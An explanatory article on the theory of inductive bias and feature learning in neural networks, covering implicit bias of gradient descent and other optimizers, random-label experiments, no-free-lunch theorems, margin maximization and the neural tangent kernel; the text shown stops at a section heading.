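# The theory of inductive bias and feature learning in neural networks

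## What are inductive bias and feature learning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which training changes until the function reproduces a set of examples. A large network can reproduce these examples with many different functions, which give different answers on new inputs. The inductive bias of a learning procedure is its preference for some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Feature learning happens when training changes the intermediate quantities, or features, that a network computes from its input, rather than only reweighting the ones it started with. The two subjects are related because a network's features affect which functions it can easily learn.

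### Networks and training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a training run into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture gives the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and θ is the set of parameters, or adjustable numbers. Most parameters are weights, which multiply other numbers.

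Most architectures stack layers. A layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce on a given input are called activations. A feature is a quantity that hidden layers compute from the input and later layers use, such as a number that is large when an image has a vertical edge in one corner. The word has a narrower definition in some theories.

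The dataset consists of pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct outputs. The training loss L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, often as an average squared difference, and a loss of zero means a perfect fit. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random, and lowers the loss step by step. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the other way:

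θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Theorists often simplify the analysis by letting the step size shrink to zero, so that the parameters follow a smooth curve given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This idealization, called gradient flow, is much easier to solve, but it leaves out every effect of finite steps and random batches.

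The theory also makes frequent use of kernels. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are; the simplest is the dot product. A kernel method predicts by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), and training sets only the coefficients αᵢ. Training doesn't change the similarity scores, so a kernel method is a natural model of a learner with fixed features. The choice of features can matter a great deal. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, applied a standard kernel to the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got 46% of the test images wrong. When they passed the images through 32,000 random filters before applying the kernel, the error fell to 17%.

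A network can train in the lazy regime, where its hidden features barely change and it behaves much like a kernel method, or in the rich regime, where it develops new features. The scale of its initial weights strongly affects which happens. Researchers still disagree about what counts as feature learning. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone accepts that it at least requires the hidden activations on a given input to change from their initial values.

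### One equation, two unknowns

The basic problem appears even in a model with two weights and no hidden layer, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. A perfect fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which is one equation in two unknowns. Every pair of weights of the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) satisfies it, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5).

| Weights | Output at (1, 2) | Output at (2, 4) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
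|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

The solutions make the same predictions only on the training input and its multiples. They all have zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss includes no penalty on large weights.

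That kind of preference is an implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimizer and its starting point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the near-synonym "implicit regularization" and warns that it does not guarantee good generalization, meaning good performance on new inputs. For example, if the true rule here is y = 5x₁, then (1, 2) is the wrong answer.

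A learner can also be biased because it cannot represent some functions at all. The two-weight model, for example, cannot represent y = x₁², whatever the data. Machine learning textbooks distinguish this restriction bias from a preference among the functions the learner can represent. For a long time, the standard explanation of why learning works relied heavily on restriction.

### The random-label experiments

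*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) lays out that older explanation. The capacity of a class of functions is, roughly, how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small relative to the number of examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error, the expected error on new data from the same source, for every function in the class at once. The training error is then a fair guide to how well whichever function training picks will perform on new data. On this account, a network generalizes because its limited capacity prevents it from fitting arbitrary labels.

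In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They replaced every label in the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result without changing the networks or the optimizer settings. Training neither stalled nor struggled, even though random labels leave nothing to learn. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularizers, which are common additions to training that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

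| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

A small Inception network, a convolutional image classifier, memorized 50,000 random labels. Trained with the same settings on the real labels, it reached almost 86% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 10% for chance on ten classes. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without retuning.

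The small Inception network had the same architecture, size and optimizer in both runs, so these alone cannot explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points in the first run and about 90 points in the second.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why SGD cannot in practice be reaching only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions that the architecture can express. If it were, the network could not have fitted the random labels, and its high true error would have shown up during training. Explicit regularizers do not account for the network's generalization either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularizers mattered more on ImageNet, where removing all of them cut accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

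Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result look less surprising. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, 2n + d is 102,352, about a sixteenth of the number of weights in the small Inception network.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. Low capacity is the condition for a guarantee that holds for any data, and a learner without that guarantee may still do well on particular data. The experiment also leaves room for bounds that depend on the trained network itself, for instance on how confidently it classifies its examples, though Sterkenburg and colleagues note that such bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. The experiment does rule out an explanation from capacity alone. These networks could have memorized the real images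 too, acting as what Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6*, calls a filing cabinet, which stores every training pair and is useless on anything new. Something other than capacity led them to a solution that also works on new images.

Even the networks trained on random labels probably did more than memorize. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained networks first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, but it could also hurt because the later layers had specialized. So networks can learn useful features from the inputs even when the labels carry no information.

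### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, show that no inductive bias is right for every problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight types. The learner knows whether each of six types is tasty and must guess for the other two. There are four possible ways to label those two. Any guess gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so the average error is 1/2. In general, when all possible labelings are weighted equally, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on unseen inputs with two possible labels.

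The No Free Lunch theorems have consequences that sound absurd. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a scientist who tries several methods on held-out data and then adopts the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as a colleague who adopts the one that did best.

The weak point is the equal weighting of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, since under it the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Wolpert uses it to isolate how performance depends on the algorithm's alignment with the problems it meets, and does not defend it as a description of the world. One therefore has to show that real problems depart from uniformity in a direction that suits the algorithm, not just that they depart from it.

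Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets share a good deal of structure and that neural networks share a bias toward it. A random labeling is almost always incompressible, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the list of labels can print it. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and most compressed to far less than the size random labels would need. They also fed tables of data from domains such as airline delays into networks designed for photographs, and found that these networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones.

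Researchers disagree about whether "simple" is the right word for that preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a preference simple does not show that it leads to good predictions. But both sides accept that a complete explanation of why a network generalizes needs a premise about the network's bias and another about the structure of real data. In the two-weight example, we cannot tell whether (1, 2) is a good answer by studying gradient descent alone.

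### Three choices that training makes

The discussion so far has covered only which function training finds. Training also determines which features the network computes along the way and how the computation is divided among its layers. All three can vary separately, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same thing.

The choice of function, illustrated in the table above, can depend on details that seem purely technical. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) lists reliance on robust or spurious features among the things that an optimizer can change while the training loss stays the same. To predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, we have to know which function it computes, because several functions can get a good test score. For example, a test made up only of multiples of (1, 2) can't distinguish (1, 2) from (5, 0).

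Two networks can also compute the same function with different features. Suppose two networks, with the ReLU left out for simplicity, both compute f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂. One has a single hidden unit that computes x₁ + 2x₂ and passes it to the output. The other has two hidden units that copy x₁ and x₂, and its output layer combines them. Only the first network computes the weighted sum before the output layer.

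Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this freedom in two-layer linear networks and checked their analysis with simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar internal representations but different functions, or similar functions but different representations. The freedom remains even when a network must generalize well or be robust to input noise, but robustness to noise in the weights narrows it and pushes the network towards task-specific representations. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar evidence from a small demonstration, in which two networks each reached about 0.99 accuracy on the same task but their hidden units had visibly different boundaries. Part of that difference may be trivial, because the comparison paired units by index and the order of hidden units is arbitrary.

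The features a network learns determine what someone inspecting it can find. A search for a single feature behind a behaviour can fail in one network and succeed in another that behaves identically.

The contribution of each layer can vary even when the features are the same up to scale. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest case, a network that learns to copy its input from noisy examples. In one dimension, the network multiplies its input by a number a in the first layer and by b in the second, so it copies correctly whenever ab = 1. The pairs (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1) all satisfy this and have the same loss averaged over the data. Gradient flow would stop at whichever correct pair it reached first, but the noise in SGD's gradients makes it keep drifting until it settles at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started.

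The split matters when we test a component by changing it and watching the output. The networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but adding 1 to the hidden value raises the output by 1 in the first and by only 0.1 in the second.

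## Which solution does gradient descent pick when many fit the data?

We can show with a few lines of algebra why gradient descent, started from zero weights, fits the example x = (1, 2), y = 5 with the weights (1, 2). For classification and for deeper networks, the answer is more complicated and depends on the loss function and the optimizer.

### Least squares

Take the squared loss L(w) = ½(w·x − y)², where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the model's output. Its gradient is

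∇L(w) = (w·x − y) x

The bracket is a single number, so every gradient is a multiple of the input x. Weights that start at zero therefore remain multiples of x, with the form a(1, 2). The output on the example is then 5a, which equals 5 only when a = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps reach (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and each step halves the remaining error.

The solutions (1 + 2t, 2 − t) have squared length 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0, so (1, 2) is the shortest. The same argument works for many training examples, because each gradient is then a weighted sum of the inputs, and the only solution of that form is the one with the smallest norm, or length.

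The solution depends on the starting point as well as the optimizer. Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the data, so it ends at the solution closest to where it started. For example, if it starts at (2, 0), it ends at (2.6, 1.2).

### Classification

A linear classifier with labels y = +1 or −1 predicts the sign of w·x. Two common losses are the exponential loss e^(−u) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. Neither loss reaches zero at any finite u. If the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly, then making those weights larger always lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore never reaches a minimum, and the weights grow without bound. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, since doubling all the weights changes no prediction.

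Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the direction goes. The margin of a classifier is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training examples after the weights are scaled to length one. Geometrically, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. For any starting point and any small enough constant step size, the weights after t steps are

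w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example, and its direction maximizes the margin. For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates.

The exponential tail of the loss produces this result. An example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−u), so an example with u = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with u = 20. As the weights grow, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary, and the direction of the weights becomes a combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator. Unlike in least squares, the starting point has no effect on the final direction.

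However, convergence is very slow. Because the remainder is bounded while the main term grows like log t, the directional error is about C/log t for some constant C. To halve the error reached at step 1,000, log t must double, which takes until step 1,000,000. Halving it again takes until step 10¹². The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so it drops about a thousandfold between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues give an example that does converge this slowly, so the rate is not just a weakness of the proof. They suggest that this slow convergence explains why further training can improve a classifier whose training error is already zero, even while its loss on held-out data rises. It also means that a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of the direction in the theorem.

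### Deep networks

The theory extends to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for a fixed number L. A ReLU network is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers, if it has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer) or skip connections (which carry a signal past a layer). For homogeneous networks, the normalized margin is the smallest value of y f(x; θ) over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

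Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow once the loss is low enough that every training example is correctly classified. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and its difference from the true one tends to zero. Any direction in which the weights settle is a stationary point of this problem:

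minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example i

The normalized margin can again grow slowly. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Lyu and Li did not prove that the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges, and they gave a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length for homogeneous networks built from the usual kinds of layer. For these networks, the direction therefore converges, and so do the predictions, up to scale. In the paper's experiments, the margins also settled in DenseNet, an image classifier that the theorem doesn't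 cover because it has biases and skip connections.

A stationary point may not have the best margin. The limiting weights satisfy the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT) conditions for an optimum, but these can also hold at points that are not optimal, just as a function can have zero slope away from its minimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that in two-layer ReLU networks the limit may not even be a local optimum. For some datasets this happens with positive probability from a random start.

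Gradient flow can fit the data without finding the smallest weights that do so. Suppose a network with two hidden ReLU neurons is trained on two positive examples, (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and the first neuron's weights start along (0, 1) and the second's along (0, −1). The second neuron outputs zero on both examples, so its gradient is zero and it never moves. The first neuron has to fit both examples and, by symmetry, keeps pointing along (0, 1). An output of 1 on both examples then requires weights whose squares sum to 2, whereas a network with one neuron along each example would need a sum of only about 0.97. Adding even a tiny second neuron along (4, 1) would allow a smaller sum, but gradient flow cannot create one.

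Vardi and colleagues worked out what is guaranteed for several kinds of two-layer network:

| Two-layer network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| Some connections missing, no shared weights | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |
| The same, if no hidden neuron's weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum | May not be a local optimum |
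| The same, if every hidden neuron has nonzero input on every example | Global optimum | Local optimum, may not be global |
| Shared weights, as in convolutional networks, under the same condition | May not be a local optimum | May not be a local optimum |

Except for the result on fully connected ReLU networks, the negative entries come from specially chosen starting points, and nobody has shown how often ordinary training reaches such cases. So "gradient descent maximizes the margin" is a theorem about linear classifiers and fully connected linear networks, but at best a rough guide for ReLU networks.

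### Other optimizers

These results assume gradient descent, and a different optimizer can produce a different classifier from the same data. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The table shows where each ends up when it starts from zero and trains on the single positive example (1, 2).

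| Optimizer | Final direction | Size it keeps small | Output at (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Length of the weight vector | −1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | Largest single weight | +1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | Sum of absolute weights | −2 |

Each optimizer finds the weights with the largest margin relative to its own measure of their size. If no weight can exceed 1, for instance, the weights (1, 1) give an output of 3 on the training example, while (1, 2), scaled down to (0.5, 1), gives 2.5. The optimizers' predictions also differ on the new input (3, −2), which sign descent puts in the positive class and the other two put in the negative class.

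This matters because developers mostly train language models with Adam and, more recently, Muon, rather than with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. When gradients change slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign descent. Muon works on a whole weight matrix. It replaces the averaged gradient UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches different directions), with UVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1.

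Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that both optimizers have a margin bias of their own. Adam tends to a stationary point of the margin problem that measures size by the largest single weight, as for sign descent. Muon's measure is the largest singular value of any weight matrix. The theorems need a long list of assumptions:

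- The network is homogeneous and smooth in its weights, which admits squared ReLU but not ReLU itself.
- The task has two classes, and each step uses the full dataset in continuous time.
- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), though not so fast that the weights stop growing.
- The direction of the weights converges to one that classifies every example correctly.
- Adam has no stability constant, the small number that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and Muon computes UVᵀ exactly.

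The experiments seem to support the theory better than this list might suggest. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images. The optimizers scored highest on the margins the theory assigns to them, and the same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU.

The assumption about the learning rate turned out to be important. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, with some help from AI tools on the proofs, studied learning rates proportional to t^α. For a three-layer network their results are as follows:

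| Exponent α | What Adam tends to maximize |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | Margin relative to the largest weight |
| −0.67 to −0.17 | The same, provided that the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| Above −0.17, including a constant rate | A weighted version of gradient descent's margin, with weights that depend on the run |

The last row covers constant and slowly falling learning rates, which are common in practice. With these, the loss falls exponentially, and the gradients shrink so fast that the large early ones still dominate Adam's running average of squared gradients. Every entry of this average then decays by the same factor, so Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, in ratios that the early gradients fixed. Runs on the same data from different starting weights can therefore end in different directions. Gronich and Vardi prove that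 for deep linear networks, no nonconstant convex function of the weights describes all the outcomes. This rules out the square of any norm, and therefore any ordinary margin. As of November 2026, it was still an open question whether the condition in the middle row is necessary.

Their three-layer ReLU networks behaved much as predicted. The margin relative to the largest weight was highest with α = −0.7, and it was small and falling with α = −0.1 and α = 0. The ordering stayed the same when they restored Adam's usual stability constant of 10⁻⁸, although in theory that constant must eventually dominate the shrinking gradients and make Adam behave much like gradient descent.

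The same kind of detail undoes the result for Muon, at least for linear classifiers. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so the standard implementation divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that this version ends at the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent if the step size is small enough. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the division no longer brings it up to a standard size. The polynomial is almost a straight line near zero, so it multiplies all the tiny singular values by nearly the same number instead of evening them out. Each update is then a gradient descent step plus an error, and the errors have a finite total, so they can't change the final direction.

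When the only training example is the matrix diag(2, 1), gradient descent and practical Muon both end with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while ideal Muon ends with equal weights. If we remove the constant but keep the five polynomial steps, the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger settles between 5/9 and 3/4, which maximizes neither margin. Wu and colleagues recovered ideal Muon's classifier with a simpler polynomial by slowly increasing the number of polynomial steps during training.

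It is unclear how much the final direction matters for real training runs. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, Muon starts to behave like gradient descent only when the gradients are tiny, and many runs will stop long before then. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the change happened earlier with a larger constant. The ideal version of an optimizer may be the better guide to a run of ordinary length, even where the theorem about its final direction is false.

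### ReLU regression

The results for squared loss are more negative. When linear regression starts from zero weights, training always ends at the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector, so we can describe the bias with a fixed score, the vector's length. Researchers hoped to find a similar score for networks, but the one proposed in early work on matrix factorization, a kind of two-layer linear network, turned out to be wrong. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that for a single ReLU neuron no such score exists, except one that is constant on all nonzero weights.

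Their counterexample has three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two force the weights to be (5, −1, s). The third only requires the neuron's input to be zero or negative, which for any positive γ means s ≤ 1. The shortest solution has s = 0.

From zero weights, the first two examples initially push the second weight above zero. The neuron then gives a positive output on the third example, and the gradient from that example pushes the second and third weights down. Later the second weight drops towards −1, and the neuron outputs zero on the third example. The third weight doesn't change after that. It ends at about −0.04 when γ = 1 and about −0.21 when γ = 5. The two problems have the same set of solutions, so any fixed score that explained both outcomes would have to be equal at both endpoints. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to show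 that such a score must be the same for every nonzero weight vector.

A neuron with a strictly increasing activation function never becomes inactive in this way, and gradient flow then ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. Even for ReLU, if training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data. The theorem therefore rules out an exact law but not an approximate one, and Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for approximate scores or scores that depend on the data.

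In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the approximate law is quite accurate when random inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. Such inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so fitting one example barely affects the others. A single ReLU neuron then fits all the positive targets exactly and outputs zero for all the negative ones. With one positive and one negative neuron, each fits the targets of its own sign.

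Gradient descent's solution differs from the smallest-norm solution by a distance of order √(n/d) for n examples with d independent inputs of equal variance. The distance is small but not zero, because examples on which a neuron eventually outputs zero still affect its weights early in training. If all the targets are positive, a single neuron reaches the smallest-norm solution exactly.

The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order n², where n is the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require a million dimensions or more. It also assumes that the neurons start active on every example. In simulations with a random start, the neuron stayed inactive on positive-target examples where it began inactive, and training got stuck at a poor fit. The result is reassuring about the size of the deviation, but it covers only one or two neurons and so provides little evidence about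 larger networks.

### Estimating the bias of a real network

No theorem covers most networks that people train. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias instead. They assume that the trained weights minimize the loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so ∇R = −∇L. We can compute −∇L, choose a family of penalties, and fit the penalty's strength by regression.

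In the two-weight example, suppose we stop after one step, at (0.5, 1), where −∇L is (2.5, 5). The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has gradient λ(0.5, 1) there, so λ must be 5 for this point to minimize the penalized loss. The same calculation gives λ ≈ 1.67 after two steps and about 0.71 after three. Stopping early is thus equivalent to a penalty on large weights that weakens as training continues, which agrees with an existing theorem about early stopping.

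Rudoler and colleagues recovered this fading penalty in linear regression with ten inputs. They also trained deep ReLU networks with known penalties and estimated the penalties' strengths accurately, except when they were very weak or very strong.

Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, was a harder test. Earlier theory for linear models treats it as an adaptive penalty on squared weights. In networks trained on MNIST, a simple penalty of that kind explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance. Even a good fit would not have been conclusive, since different penalties can have similar gradients.

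The method also can't detect the bias this section began with. At (1, 2) the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero, even though gradient descent has picked the shortest of infinitely many solutions. Rudoler and colleagues compare each update with the gradient in another version of the method, but this doesn't help, because plain gradient descent follows the gradient at every step. The method measures how training departs from minimizing the loss, while the preference for (1, 2) comes from the starting point and the directions in which the data allow the weights to move.

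## What does a network learn if its features stay fixed?

Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. This result doesn't apply directly to a network, which isn't linear in its weights. But a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so if training moves the weights only a short way, as in the lazy regime, we can replace the network with a linear model and work out exactly what it will learn.

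### Turning a network into a kernel method

Let θ₀ be the initial weights. The linearized network keeps only the first-order change in the output as the weights move away from θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output on x changes per unit change in each weight. It depends on x in a complicated way, but training doesn't change it, so the linearized network is linear regression on a fixed set of features, one for each weight. These are features in a looser sense than hidden activations, since no later layer uses them.

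Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel that belongs to these features:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on x′ moves the output on x. To see how it governs training, take n examples and the squared loss L = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Under gradient flow the weights move at the rate −(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). Taking the dot product with ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the output on any input x changes:

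df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This equation holds for any smooth network if we recompute the kernel from the current weights at every moment, but then it is usually too hard to solve. In the linearized network the kernel is constant. If the initial output is zero, training ends at the ordinary kernel regression solution f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where α = K⁻¹y and K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs.

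If a lazy network's initial output is not zero, its trained output includes a random term that vanishes on the training inputs but not elsewhere. Two lazy networks with different random initializations can therefore fit the same data and still make different predictions on new inputs.

### Why very wide networks are lazy

In the standard scaling, the initial weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, which keeps the activations at a steady size. A small example shows what this does to training. Take m hidden units without a ReLU:

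f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼbⱼx

Every weight starts at +1 or −1, with half of the products aⱼbⱼ equal to +1 and half equal to −1, so the output starts at zero. We then train by gradient flow until f(1) = 1.

| Width m | Change in each weight | Change in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% to 27% | 12% |
| 100 | about 5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | about 0.5% | 0.005% |

In the widest network, each of the 10,000 hidden units adds only about 0.0001 to the output, but these contributions all have the same sign, so they total about 1. The kernel changes even less than the weights do, because half of the weights grow and half shrink, and their effects on the kernel nearly cancel.

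Jacot and colleagues proved that something similar happens in deep, fully connected networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK approaches a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on their random draw. It then stays constant throughout training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that with a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linearization stays at most of order 1/√m throughout training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave a guarantee for ReLU networks of finite width, but the required width grows polynomially with the number of examples.

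The experiments by Lee and colleagues agree with the toy example. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers fell like 1/√m, and the change in the kernel fell roughly like 1/m. They also trained a residual network, an image classifier with skip connections, on all of CIFAR-10. It had 1,024 channels per layer, and its linearized version followed it closely. However, they kept the learning rates small and found that, for a given width, the linear approximation gets worse as the dataset grows.

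### Fast and slow functions

The fixed kernel makes some functions much easier to learn than others. Suppose there are two training inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.98 to the other. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors on them, the training equation becomes

de₁/dt = −½(e₁ + 0.98e₂)
de₂/dt = −½(0.98e₁ + e₂)

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the errors shrinks at rate 0.99, and subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks at rate 0.01. If both targets are 1, the error falls by 99% by about time 4.7, but if the targets are 1 and −1, the same reduction takes until about time 460. The network can fit either pair, but it is very slow to learn different outputs for inputs that are similar under its kernel.

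With more examples, the kernel's eigenfunctions take the place of the sum and the difference. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern that the kernel only rescales, so that (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ)φ(xᵢ) = λφ(x), where the number λ is its eigenvalue. We can split the initial error into eigenfunctions, and each part decays independently as e^(−λt). A part with an eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn as a part with an eigenvalue of 1. Raising the learning rate doesn't remove this difference, because the largest eigenvalue limits how large a step training can take without overshooting.

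Real data have gaps of this size. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues measured top eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is almost constant, so the network learns the average output about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They also chose a target that differed from the initial function only along the second eigenfunction, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Wider networks followed the predicted straight path to the target more closely. The narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

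Smooth functions usually have the large eigenvalues. Multiplying a function by a slowly varying kernel and averaging over the data blurs it. Broad patterns survive the blurring, but the peaks and troughs of a rapidly oscillating pattern cancel. For the kernel e^(x·x′) and points spread evenly around a circle, a wave that completes one cycle has an eigenvalue of 0.57, and waves with two, three and four cycles have eigenvalues of 0.14, 0.022 and 0.0027. The four-cycle wave therefore takes about 200 times as long to learn as the one-cycle wave. This preference for slowly varying functions is called spectral bias.

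The bias remains even if training runs to the end. In the two-input example, the weights must move ten times as far to fit the targets 1 and −1 as to fit 1 and 1. Lazy training finds the perfect fit that moves the weights least, so between training points it produces the smoothest function the kernel allows. Jacot and colleagues expect much of the noise in noisy labels to lie along the slow eigenfunctions, so stopping early can also help.

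### What sets the eigenvalues

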